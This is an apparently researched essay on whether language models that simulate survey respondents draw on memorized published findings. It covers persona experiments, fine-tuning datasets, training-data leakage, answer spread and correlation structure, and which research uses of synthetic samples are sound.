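AI systems can also forecast much more than the results of experiments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting systems with ten professional forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. The professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Systems that forecast this well may predict experiments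 the same way, by combining base rates with the details of the case.

A researcher could test whether simulating respondents improves predictions by having one model predict the same experiments twice, once through personas and once directly. If the direct forecasts are as accurate, the personas are unnecessary. Comparing Vivalt's results with those of Ashokkumar and colleagues can't show whether personas help, because the models, topics and measures all differ.

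Another test is whether the model predicts how an effect differs between groups. The QUT article reports that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups, with somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. When a message affects everyone about equally, one prediction suits every group, so effects that differ are more informative. If a message raises support by four points among Democrats and lowers it by four among Republicans, a model that predicts a gain for everyone will be wrong about the Republicans. A model that got both right might still be using a stereotype about the parties, so the best cases would be differences that surprised the experimenters.

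Models have more trouble with interactions, which are effects that depend on a second factor. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a study by Cui and colleagues that used GPT-4 as the participant in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. That gap probably exaggerates its difficulty with interactions. In an experiment with two factors of two levels each, an interaction, measured as the difference between two differences, has twice the standard error of a main effect. A larger share of the published interactions may therefore be flukes that human participants would not reproduce either. GPT-4 could also have read about most of these experiments, so the result is better evidence of how it performs on known designs than on new ones.

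### Training models on past experiments

If models predict the results of new experiments by generalizing from old ones, training them on more experiments should help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They used it to fine-tune existing models (train them further on a narrower kind of data) and tested the models on studies left out of this training.

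The best fine-tuned model, based on Qwen2.5-14B, matched the distribution of people's answers in unseen studies 26% better than Qwen did before fine-tuning and 13% better than the much larger GPT-4o. In another version of the abstract by Kolluri and colleagues, the first gain is 36%. The improvement was 71% when the researchers trained a model on some conditions of a study and tested it on the others.

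The last figure is the least relevant to new surveys. A model that has seen part of a study already has the questions, the answer scale and the rough pattern of responses, so it only has to predict what the new condition changes. Predicting an entirely new study is harder and more useful.

Even there, a model can match the distribution of answers better without any insight into the people described. It can learn from 2.9 million answers that respondents often pick the middle of a scale, favor round numbers or agree more than they disagree, and these habits carry over to almost any questionnaire. A researcher could estimate how much they improve the match by training a second model on the same answers after shuffling them among participants within each condition. Shuffling would preserve the distributions but break the link between a person's description and their answer, so any advantage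 of the original model would come from using the descriptions.

The 26% gain is on studies that were "unseen" only in the sense that they were absent from the fine-tuning data. The underlying Qwen model may have been trained on text about them earlier. Fine-tuning added no exposure to these studies, so the gain can't come directly from memorizing their results at that stage. But fine-tuning could still have taught the model to make better use of findings it had already learned.

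The same problem affects *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), which divides the experiments collected by Cui and colleagues into 63 studies for training and a separate set for testing. That dataset has published averages rather than individual answers, so the researchers used the averages to create artificial respondents for training. One management study became 1,189 artificial respondents with 32,103 answers. Training on these respondents can teach a model how conditions differ, but not how real people with different backgrounds differ unless the published statistics include that information.

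Economists have used games, in which each player's payoff depends on what the others choose, to test fine distinctions between old and new situations. An abstract reprinted in National Affairs' *thinking about issues* describes AI agents that researchers built from people's choices in a few "seed" games. In preregistered experiments, the agents predicted people's first moves in 1,500 other games. On average, they outperformed both standard game theory and a model of how many steps ahead people reason, as well as agents without the human data.

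For a few separate, newly designed games, the agents' predictions were also more accurate than the most relevant published human data. A model that only repeated published results could not have done that, so this is some of the clearest evidence of generalization. Games may be an easy case, though, because a model can reason from the payoffs stated in their rules, which it can't do for a survey question such as how important God is in someone's life.

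### New questions without an experiment

Rotem Monsa and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem asked GPT-4 to predict average answers to new personality items. They first had GPT-4 write two questionnaires, according to the Chinese news report *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应* (冯, 2026). GPT-4 based one on the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, and the other on an astrology textbook. Six hundred people then rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale.

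GPT-4 made its predictions before any of the participants answered, and TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reports that it did so months earlier. *How Artificial Intelligence deciphered the blueprint of human psychology*, on the blog of the telecom company Primetel, gives the correlations between predicted and actual averages as 0.71 for the DSM-5 items and 0.85 for the astrology items.

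No published answers to these items existed, so GPT-4 could not have recalled them. But the predictions may need little more than common sense. One DSM-5 statement is about often suspecting other people's motives, and another is about finding it easy to trust them. Most people would rather describe themselves as trusting than as suspicious, so anyone who knows this can guess which statement gets more agreement. The higher correlation for astrology fits that explanation, because GPT-4 didn't need a scientifically sound description of personality to predict the averages. A good control would be to have another group rate how desirable each statement sounds and then check whether those ratings predict the averages equally well. Monsa also expects weaker results in other languages and cultures, since models learn mostly from English text.

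Opinion polls are a harder test because the share of a population that supports a particular policy is difficult to guess. The polling firm Verasight has reported that synthetic samples missed real results by about 2 percentage points on much-polled questions and by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent ones. This difference is what one would expect if models rely on published polls. The 2-point error is close to what chance alone would produce, since two surveys of 1,000 people each, taken on the same day, would differ by an average of 1.8 points on an evenly divided question.

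However, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a typical error and the other is the worst case, which will look bad in any long list of questions. Verasight also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells surveys of real people, and its *2026 SPSP Omnibus Survey Report* (2026) invites readers who are planning a survey to get in touch. The Pew Research Center also found problems with synthetic samples, and Smith (2026) notes in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that they tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

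The omnibus report could provide an independent test of the contrast. People attending a psychology conference wrote its 190 questions, and 5,000 American adults answered them between March 11 and 16, 2026, each seeing about a fifth of the list. A model with a training cutoff before March cannot have read the answers. Researchers could have judges rate, without seeing any results, how often pollsters had asked something similar before, then check whether a model's average error rises as questions become less familiar. They would also have to allow for noise in the human answers. For example, a question on bias in the justice system had 504 respondents, giving a margin of error of about 4 points.

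*Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tests reliance on published answers in another way, by varying what the prompt tells the model about a country. Models estimated how much people in 125 countries think their compatriots support climate action. The researchers added facts about each country in stages and expected accuracy to rise each time, most of all when they added how many people were willing to contribute themselves. Claude and Llama behaved as expected, but GPT and Gemini became less accurate at the fifth stage because they gave too much weight to people's own willingness when estimating how they saw their compatriots.

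That mistake is evidence against simple recall by GPT and Gemini. A model repeating a published figure for each country should not have been misled by an additional fact. But the mistake doesn't show that the models were simulating individuals, since the prompts described whole countries.

### Why before and after are hard to compare

The obvious way to measure recall is to compare a model's errors on results published before its training cutoff with its errors on later results. If it does worse on the later ones, memory could explain the difference, but so could other differences between the two sets of studies.

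Topics change, and some are easier to predict than others. Vivalt's data contain a striking example, even though all of her papers appeared after the cutoff of the models in question. She reports average errors for the 36 papers released from January on and for the 21 released from May on. Subtracting one from the other gives the averages for the 15 papers from January to April:

| Mean squared error | 15 papers, January to April | 21 papers, from May |
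|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.054 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.045 | 0.023 |
| Always predicting no effect | 0.149 | 0.040 |

GPT-5.5's error was half as large on the later papers. This is not evidence that models forecast better beyond their training data, because the earlier papers reported much larger effects (last row), which left more room for error. Compared with predicting no effect, GPT-5.5 did worse on the later papers. Its error was 58% of that benchmark's error on the later papers and 30% on the earlier ones.

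The difference in this second comparison is more likely to come from a few early papers with large effects in a predictable direction than from GPT-5.5 having read some of the early papers. GPT-5.1, an older model whose training text presumably ends sooner, shows the same pattern, with 75% against 36%. A change of topics can therefore look like either an improvement or a decline, depending on the measure.

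Results often circulate as preprints, conference talks or press releases long before a journal publishes them, so the publication date doesn't show whether a model could have read them. Vivalt searched for the earliest public trace of each study's findings and excluded studies with earlier disclosures. She also told the models to report any result they remembered. They reported none from the 39 papers that passed the search but did recognize some from the excluded papers, which serve as a positive control.

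Vivalt further argues that one leaked paper would barely change the overall result. Had Astra's error on one of its 21 papers been zero because of a leak, dropping that paper would raise the average only from 0.0213 to

0.0213 × 21 / 20 ≈ 0.0224

This holds only if the model would have forecast the leaked paper reasonably well anyway. A few papers with very large errors drive the averages in her data. If the leak had saved Astra from one such error, say of 0.2, its average without the leak would have been

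(0.0213 × 21 + 0.2) / 21 ≈ 0.031

which is not far below the 0.035 from using the other papers' average effect. Leaks therefore matter most for surprising results, and these are also the results people are most likely to discuss before publication.

A study that was unpublished when GPT-4 was trained may be in the training data of every model released since. Researchers can't always go back to the older model. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku while the climate study was under way, and the researchers had to run an additional test on Claude Haiku 4.5. A provider's stated training cutoff is also hard for outsiders to verify.

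Finally, new questions may be harder for everyone. Pollsters ask about a new law when people have barely heard of it, and answers then depend heavily on wording. Human forecasters can serve as a control. If a model's typical error rises from 3 points on old questions to 8 on new ones, while people's rises from 5 to 9, the extra increase for the model is

(8 − 3) − (9 − 5) = 1 point

and most of the apparent effect of memory disappears. Even this comparison can mislead, because people who follow politics remember old polls too. If both the model and the forecasters lose the help of published results, the subtraction hides the very effect that the researcher wants to measure. Forecasters who rarely read about polls would make a better control group.

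### Models trained on text up to a fixed date

A cleaner design varies the training text and keeps the questions the same. Researchers would train two models in the same way, one on text up to the end of 2016 and the other on text up to the end of 2020. Both would then predict surveys first published in 2018, which only the second could have read, and surveys first published in 2022, which neither could. If E is a model's average error, the benefit of the later text for the 2018 surveys is

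[E₂₀₁₆(2018) − E₂₀₂₀(2018)] − [E₂₀₁₆(2022) − E₂₀₂₀(2022)]

Subtracting the second bracket removes any general advantage of the later model. For example, if the earlier model's error is 7 points on the 2018 surveys and 8 on the 2022 surveys, and the later model's is 4 and 7, the benefit is (7 − 4) − (8 − 7) = 2 points. Because both models answer the same questions, it doesn't matter whether the 2018 surveys are harder than others.

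Recall of findings would still explain only part of those 2 points, because the later model was also trained on four more years of news, and news from 2018 helps more with opinion in 2018 than with opinion in 2022. To isolate the effect of the survey reports, the researchers would need a third model, trained on text up to 2020 with every report of the 2018 results removed. Finding all the paraphrases would be difficult.

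The same test could use a much older cutoff. A model trained only on text from before the first World Values Survey in 1981 could not have read any of the survey's results. Researchers could have it answer the trust question as a Norwegian or an Italian of the time and compare its answers with the survey's first wave. Its training text would include the countries' reputations as writers then described them, so the comparison would also be a good test of group association.

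Such a model would be less capable, because far less digitized text survives from before 1981 than from the internet era. If it failed to predict survey results, the cause might be this weakness rather than the absence of those results from its training data. Dates in archives are also unreliable. A scanned edition of an old book may have a modern introduction, and a web page dated 2015 may include a paragraph added in 2021. Researchers would have to test for leaks by asking the model about later events. No survey study appears to have used models of this kind so far.

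Commercial models with different cutoffs allow a rough version of the comparison today. On the 21 papers released from May on, which neither model should have read, Astra's mean squared error was about 9% lower than GPT-5.5's. Vivalt did not score Astra on the papers from January to April because Astra's training text might include them, but that possibility makes those papers useful for measuring recall. If Astra's advantage were much larger on them than 9%, it would probably have read some of the results.

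## Do simulated respondents differ from one another as real people do?

Survey reports mostly contain averages and differences between groups. They rarely show how individuals' answers combine, such as how many people are religious, trust strangers and also want higher taxes. A model that answers from published findings should therefore match averages better than differences between individuals.

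An invented survey shows how much the averages leave out. Two samples of six people each rate, from 1 to 5, how important religion is to them and how much they agree with raising taxes on the rich. The samples give the same answers on religion but different answers on taxes.

| Person (illustrative) | Age group | Religion, both samples | Taxes, sample A | Taxes, sample B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Younger | 1 | 1 | 5 |
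| 2 | Younger | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Younger | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | Older | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | Older | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | Older | 5 | 5 | 1 |

In both samples, each question averages 3, the older group rates religion two points higher than the younger group, and the two groups agree on taxes. The share of people choosing each answer is also the same. But the correlation between the two questions is 0.63 in sample A and −0.63 in sample B, so religious people tend to favor the tax in one sample and oppose it in the other. A report that gave the results by age would be identical for both samples, so a model that had read only the report couldn't tell them apart.

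Differences between groups also make up only a small part of how people differ. For any division into groups,

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

Suppose two groups of equal size have averages half a point apart on a five-point question, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2. Each group's average is 0.25 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.25², or about 0.06. The variance within them is 1.2², or 1.44. A model that gave each person their group's average would get both averages right but reproduce only about 4% of the total variance.

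A model that recalled the published group averages exactly would also get the gaps between groups right. But news articles tend to focus on questions where groups differ, and stereotypes can exaggerate differences between groups, as they do between nations. A model that relies on such text should match overall averages, overstate the gaps between groups and miss most of the variation within them.

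### Gaps between groups

The Pew Research Center tested digital twins, synthetic respondents that each copy the profile of a real person. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith adds that they exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

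That is the predicted pattern, but it could also have a simpler cause: the model could be giving every simulated person the most likely answer for their party. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. All the simulated Democrats and none of the simulated Republicans would support it, so a 20-point gap would become 100 points. If the real shares were 60% and 55%, every simulated person would support it and the gap would disappear.

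Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. Depending on the topic, the models exaggerated or shrank the differences between groups, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Using a survey's overall average for every group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers. A model that recalled published group results should have been much more accurate than that average. If the models relied on associations with each group, those associations were often wrong.

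Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes a similar contrast between totals and subgroups. The company's first synthetic samples came within four percentage points of the real figures on frequently asked political questions, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Some of the subgroup error is noise in the human data. In a subgroup of 50 people, chance alone produces an average error of about 5.6 points on an evenly divided question. But chance would not explain an average of 10 points unless most of the subgroups were very small.

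### Opinions that fit together too well

Someone's view on gun control weakly predicts their view on taxes. Political scientists call the strength of such links "constraint". *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites Philip Converse's classic argument that constraint is weak in the general public and strongest among people engaged in politics.

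Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The models played people with described demographic traits, and the comparison covered 52 attitude questions. One measure of constraint was the share of all variation that a single underlying scale, the first principal component, can account for. If every pair of k questions correlates at r, that share is

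(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With 52 questions, the first principal component explains 12% of the variance in answers if every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.1, and 31% if the correlation is 0.3. Barrie and Cerina found substantially more constraint (correlation between answers to different questions) in the models' answers than in people's.

They also recalculated constraint after accounting for the demographic traits in the personas. The links between answers weakened far more in the models than in people. Apparently, a simulated person's opinions go together largely because they all follow from the same few facts, such as age and education, while real people's opinions are also linked for reasons that no such profile contains. The models overemphasized the main dimension of opinion and lacked secondary ones. For example, they might have produced too few simulated people who are conservative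 about religion but not about the economy.

*Answering the persona, not the person* found the same flattening in 28 European countries. The researchers built each of 14,000 synthetic respondents from the observed attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared its answers to 15 attitude questions with that participant's. They also estimated a conditional mean for each participant, the average answer of people with the same attributes.

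| Correlation with | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | The real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of people with the same attributes | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| The matched participant | 0.28 | 0.26 | – |

The models were more typical of their groups than the groups' own members were. If a model knew nothing about a participant beyond what it got right about similar people, its expected correlation with that participant would be

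0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26

for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. The actual figures are only 0.02 higher, so almost all of the match with individuals came from matching the average of people like them.

No method could do much better from those attributes alone. But a realistic sample should at least scatter around the group averages as people do, and these samples did not. Generating the answers again added only 12% as much variation as the attributes leave unexplained in people. The simulated answers also varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the human answers.

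Libovický's self-correlation distance compares the links between answers directly. He treated each conversation with a model as one respondent and calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across conversations. He did the same across the people in a national survey. If r is the correlation between questions i and j, the distance is, up to a scaling factor,

√( Σ (r in the model − r among people)² )

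where the sum runs over all pairs. It is zero if every pair of questions is related in the same way in both. The two invented samples would be far apart on this measure, although their averages are identical.

On this measure, Mistral's distance from the Americans was 1.62, greater than that of any human population. Its correlations were too strong overall, scoring 2.80 where people score about 1.66. LLaMA 3 scored 1.70 on overall strength, almost the same as people, but its distance was still 1.29, so it must have linked the wrong questions. Across all models and settings, those with more accurate averages tended to have less realistic correlations.

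The models in this test had no personas, so their answers varied only through random word sampling. Each conversation also covered the whole questionnaire, so a model's earlier answers may have made its later ones more consistent. The models were also small. However, Barrie and Cerina found excessive constraint with personas and across 28 models, so these limitations are unlikely to fully explain the excessive constraint in this test.

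### An audit in Lithuania

Most of these studies use famous surveys that models may know well. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, instead used a spring 2020 survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work performance, engagement at work and attitudes toward change. They had 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, play 100 of these employees. The Lithuanian prompts gave 11 facts about each person, such as age, role and sector.

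A score from 0 to 1 combined several properties of the sample, such as how often each answer occurred, how strongly answers correlated and how groups differed. The best model scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89, less than 1 because 100 people never match a larger sample exactly. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that imitates how often each answer occurs and how answers correlate, scored 0.82 after the researchers fitted it to the other 163 employees.

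The copula had an advantage because it used real answers to the same questionnaire, which nobody has for a new survey. So the near tie doesn't mean the models were useless. But the copula reached 0.82 by generating respondents from correlations, without modeling what work is like, so a score at that level is not evidence that a model simulates people.

A simulated person's answers varied less from question to question than a real person's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 against 1.19. A simple classifier could tell the language models' answers from human ones almost perfectly. A statistical model trained on simulated respondents predicted real employees' results less accurately than predicting the average for everyone. The same kind of model trained on real people explained 28% of the variation.

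The audit doesn't support the prediction of exaggerated group gaps. When the researchers changed only the role in a profile, for instance from employee to manager, the answers moved by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. Changing only education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. Perhaps models have learned fewer stereotypes about Lithuanian managers than about American voters.

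The audit also tested a chain of effects. In the real data, employees with more positive attitudes toward change were more engaged (a standardized effect of 0.42), and more engaged employees rated their performance higher (0.39). The indirect effect of attitudes on performance is the product:

0.42 × 0.39 = 0.16

For seven other chains, the real data showed no indirect effect, but the models produced a statistically significant one for four of them. The models may have learned from management books that all the good features of a workplace go together, and applied this too widely. That would be a kind of recall, though of a relationship instead of an average. But the models would produce the same result if they tended to make some simulated respondents positive about everything and others negative.

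Memorized wording does not explain the scores. The models could recite at most 4.7% of the questions, and models that recited more did not score higher.

### Predicting a particular person

A simulated sample can have realistic averages, spread and correlations even if none of its members resembles the person it is meant to represent. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested how well models recover individuals' answers, using four sets of human answers and the predictions that earlier researchers' models had made for them. Two sets came from studies of digital twins built on people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The others were the voter survey that Argyle and colleagues had used with GPT-3, and SocSci210, the collection of experiments on which Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned their models.

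Ahn and colleagues rescaled all answers to a 0–100 scale and subtracted each question's human average from both the real and the predicted answers. Suppose people average 60 on a question. If one person answers 80 and the model predicts 63 for that person, the deviations are +20 and +3. The squared correlation between real and predicted deviations is the share of individual variation that the model explains. Knowing the average answer to a question can't raise this share.

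| Data and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of predicting the average for everyone | Individual variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twins in 19 new studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Digital twins in the original survey, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US voters, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

In all four cases, ignoring the description and predicting the average answer for everyone would have been more accurate. GPT-3's figure of 10.8% came mostly from questions on party and ideology, which are the easiest to predict from a political backstory.

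The descriptions did carry some information. An earlier version of the paper gave 3.05% for the first row. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions in that version to other participants, the share explained never rose above 0.03% in 10,000 repetitions.

That earlier version compared the 3.05% with a ceiling of 53.6%, from people who had answered the same questions twice. The revised ceiling is 61.2%, because the two sets of answers correlated at 0.612 about four weeks apart. The rest is noise that no predictor could explain. People's earlier answers contain noise as well, so they explain less than the ceiling:

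0.612² ≈ 37%

The fairest comparison for the original survey is therefore between 5.3% for the model and 37% for a person's own earlier answer, which is still about seven times as high.

People's stable differences are mostly in how they react to specific questions. These reactions accounted for 54.8% of individual variation, compared with 6.4% for a general tendency to give higher or lower answers. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part. A profile can indicate that someone is conservative, but not that they unexpectedly favor a carbon tax. The model did much better on ten policy questions than on the rest, presumably because the records it had read covered related views.

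Models predict a person's answers slightly better when they are given that person's other answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 election. Despite the paper's title, all the questions came from this one survey. Three open models received five demographic facts about a respondent and that person's answers to 28 questions, then predicted the answers to 14 others. The prompt also stated how the population had answered those 14 questions, so remembering the published results would have given the models no advantage.

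| Method | Answers exactly right | Spread of answers (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | – |
| Regression on demographics | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest on demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |

The random forest, a standard statistical method, learned from about 960 other respondents. The language models had no such examples, yet the best of them still got about half of the random forest's gain over always guessing the most common answer, so they must have used something about the person. But each of the 14 questions was closely related to some of the 28. For instance, a model could predict trust in the executive branch from the person's trust in other institutions, which is easier than predicting views on an unrelated subject.

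The models did worst on the question of whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China. Answers were on a scale from 0 to 10, and the models were right 23% of the time, compared with 56% for the random forest. Two of the three models gave more varied answers than real people did. These two may have inferred strong positions from a person's party, which would again exaggerate differences between groups.

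### Agents built from interviews

The best-known attempt to simulate specific individuals is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and gave a model what each person had said. On the General Social Survey, the resulting agents matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If a person repeats 80% of their answers, such an agent would match 68% of them.

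An interview gives the model much more information about a person than a profile does. Someone who talks about going to church every Sunday has already partly answered the survey's questions on religion. The agents' success on such questions comes from information about the person, not from published findings. It is little evidence of how well a model can answer from a few lines of biography.

The 85% should also be compared with a baseline. Ahn and colleagues recalculated a score of the same kind for the digital twins in the original survey. The twins reached 89.0% of the participants' own consistency, but predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6%. That baseline can't be applied to Park and colleagues' agents because the questions were different, but it does show that a figure like 85% can look impressive even when the simulation captures little about how individuals differ.

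A later test was less encouraging. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a preprint by researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. They surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer topics and had an AI system interview participants. They then simulated the respondents from no information, from demographics alone, and from demographics plus the full interview transcripts. They concluded that such simulations suit exploratory research but should not replace measurement. Like Verasight, Prolific has an interest in that conclusion, because it earns money from human participants.

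### Other reasons for narrow answers

A model that draws on published averages would probably give narrow and overly consistent answers, but at least three other causes could produce the same pattern.

One is the way researchers sample a model's answers. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probability p of each answer to

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. Suppose it gives one of two answers a probability of 70%. At a temperature of 0.7, the value that both Libovický and the Lithuanian audit used for most models, the answer comes up 77% of the time. At 0.2, it comes up 99% of the time. A model may thus represent disagreement well and still give nearly unanimous answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the model to state what percentage of a group would choose each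 option.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, did so for most of the 45 models they tested on 20 sets of human data, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic games. Their score measures how much closer a model's percentages are to the real ones than an even split between the options would be:

100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people)

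The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in percentages. Suppose people split 70, 20 and 10 across three options, and a model predicts 90, 5 and 5. The model's distance is (20 + 15 + 5)/2 = 20 points. The even split's distance, which is the score's denominator, is about 37 points, so the model scores 45. In the actual scoring, the denominator was averaged over each dataset to keep the score stable. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, and ten models did worse than an even split.

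Many of the surveys in *SimBench* had been public for years. A model that remembered their results exactly would have scored close to 100 on them, so exact recall was evidently rare, at least among the models tested, which are now old. Scores correlated at 0.94 with performance on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, so newer models would probably do better, though it is hard to know whether that would be due to better memory or better reasoning.

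*SimBench* points to a second cause, instruction tuning, which is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning improved predictions on questions where people largely agree and made them worse on questions where people are divided. Hu and colleagues argue that tuning helps models follow the task but also makes them put too much probability on a few answers. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers read the untuned models' probabilities directly but had the tuned models state percentages. Still, training an assistant to give one good answer might make it understate disagreement.

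Safety training may contribute to the narrower spread of simulated answers, but the Taiwanese study found no uniform effect. Ku and colleagues also tested versions of their three models with the tendency to refuse requests removed. The spread of answers rose from 0.85 to 0.90 of the human spread for gpt-oss but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma and from 0.84 to 0.76 for Qwen. None of the three models became more accurate.

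The third cause is a lack of information about the person. When a description predicts answers only weakly, the best guess for each person lies close to the average. If such guesses correlate with people's real answers at 0.44, their standard deviation should be only 44% of that of the real answers. The random forest's answers in Taiwan also varied less than people's, although it had no access to published survey findings. This narrowing is correct when the goal is the best prediction for each person, but it makes the answers unrealistic as a sample.

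Realistic variation would not prove that a model simulates people, either. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* proposes a way to make simulated answers correlate more as real people's do, using only published group tables. A model can also recall correlations, since political scientists have written for decades about how views on abortion, religion and party go together. The correlations that GPT-3 successfully reproduced in Argyle and colleagues' study came from a survey that researchers have analyzed very thoroughly.

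Training a model on individual people's answers can make it appear to predict how individuals differ. Ahn and colleagues tested a version of Qwen that Kolluri and colleagues had trained on people's answers in 170 of the 210 experiments. It explained 7.6% of individual variation in those experiments but only 0.7% in the other 40. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, explained 1.5% in the 170 and 1.8% in the 40. So the gain came from having seen the experiments and did not carry over to new ones. Web crawls rarely contain answers in a form so convenient for training, but the raw data of many surveys are online.

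A sharper test would compare well-known relationships with obscure ones. The 259 core questions of the World Values Survey form 33,411 pairs, too many for even thousands of publications to have discussed them all. Researchers could select well-known pairs and pairs that nobody seems to have written about, all of which correlate equally strongly among people. If a model reproduced only the well-known correlations, it would probably be recalling them. Sampling settings, assistant training and thin descriptions should affect both kinds about equally.

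## When can synthetic respondents be trusted for research?

Recall is harmless in some research but makes other research unreliable. A student who wants to know how trust in strangers varies across Europe can use a model that repeats the published figures, as long as she looks them up before citing them. But a company that has checked a model against famous surveys and now relies on it for a question nobody has asked could be badly misled. If the model passed the check by recalling the results, its success is no evidence that it can answer the new question accurately.

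Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, distinguish three uses of synthetic respondents: testing a questionnaire before fieldwork, filling in missing answers afterwards, and replacing people altogether. They consider replacement the riskiest. The table adds two uses and gives the likely effect of recall on each.

| Use | What has to be right | Effect of recall |
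|---|---|---|
| Summarizing earlier findings | The published figures | Helps, if the figures are correct and up to date |
| Testing a draft questionnaire | Very little | Mostly harmless, though a model that knows a standard question may not stumble over wording that confuses people |
| Deciding which ideas to test on people | The ranking of the ideas | Favors ideas that resemble published successes |
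| Filling in missing answers | The answers of particular people or groups | Pulls answers toward published averages |
| Replacing human respondents | Every result the researcher reports | Makes the model look better on known questions than it will be on new ones |

### From known questions to new ones

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to justify using synthetic respondents. Some researchers show that a model reproduces certain human results, then trust it on related questions without collecting more human data. For example, one group found that models behaved much like people in games that measure trust, and suggested using models to study human trust more broadly. Other researchers collect human answers to the question they are studying and use them to correct the model's answers. Hullman and colleagues accept the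 first approach for exploration but argue that only the second can support firm conclusions.

Their argument starts from a condition called No Training Leakage, which they take from *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024). For surveys, it requires that the questions used to test a model do not overlap with the model's training data. If they do overlap, the model's average error on the test questions can be a poor guide to its error on the questions the researcher cares about.

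Suppose a researcher is interested in 1,000 possible value questions. The model's training text included the results for 100 of them. It misses the human average by 2 points on those and by 10 points on the other 900, so its average error over all the questions is

(100 × 2 + 900 × 10) / 1,000 = 9.2 points

The researcher doesn't know this. She tests the model on 50 questions for which she can easily find human answers, and 40 of these happen to be among the leaked ones. Her test gives an average error of

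(40 × 2 + 10 × 10) / 50 = 3.6 points

A researcher might reasonably conclude that the model is accurate enough for her next question. But if that question has no published answer, the model's typical error is 10 points, almost three times what she expects.

Ludwig and colleagues point out that random sampling can solve this problem even if some questions have leaked. If the researcher picks 50 of the 1,000 questions at random, about five will be leaked, and her test will give an error of about 9.2 points. But she then has to pay to ask people the other 45, which she hoped to avoid. Even 9.2 is slightly lower than the error on the questions that have never had a published answer.

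Few researchers check for leakage. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human subjects. Only one, Hewitt and colleagues' study of survey experiments, tested the models on new material.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably prevent recall. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it not to use any information from after a bill's introduction, it still completed 330. These completions are much better evidence of leakage than GPT-4o's 91.2% accuracy in predicting whether a bill would pass the House, which they also attribute to leakage. Only 7.4% of the bills passed, so someone who always predicted failure would have been right 92.6% of the time.

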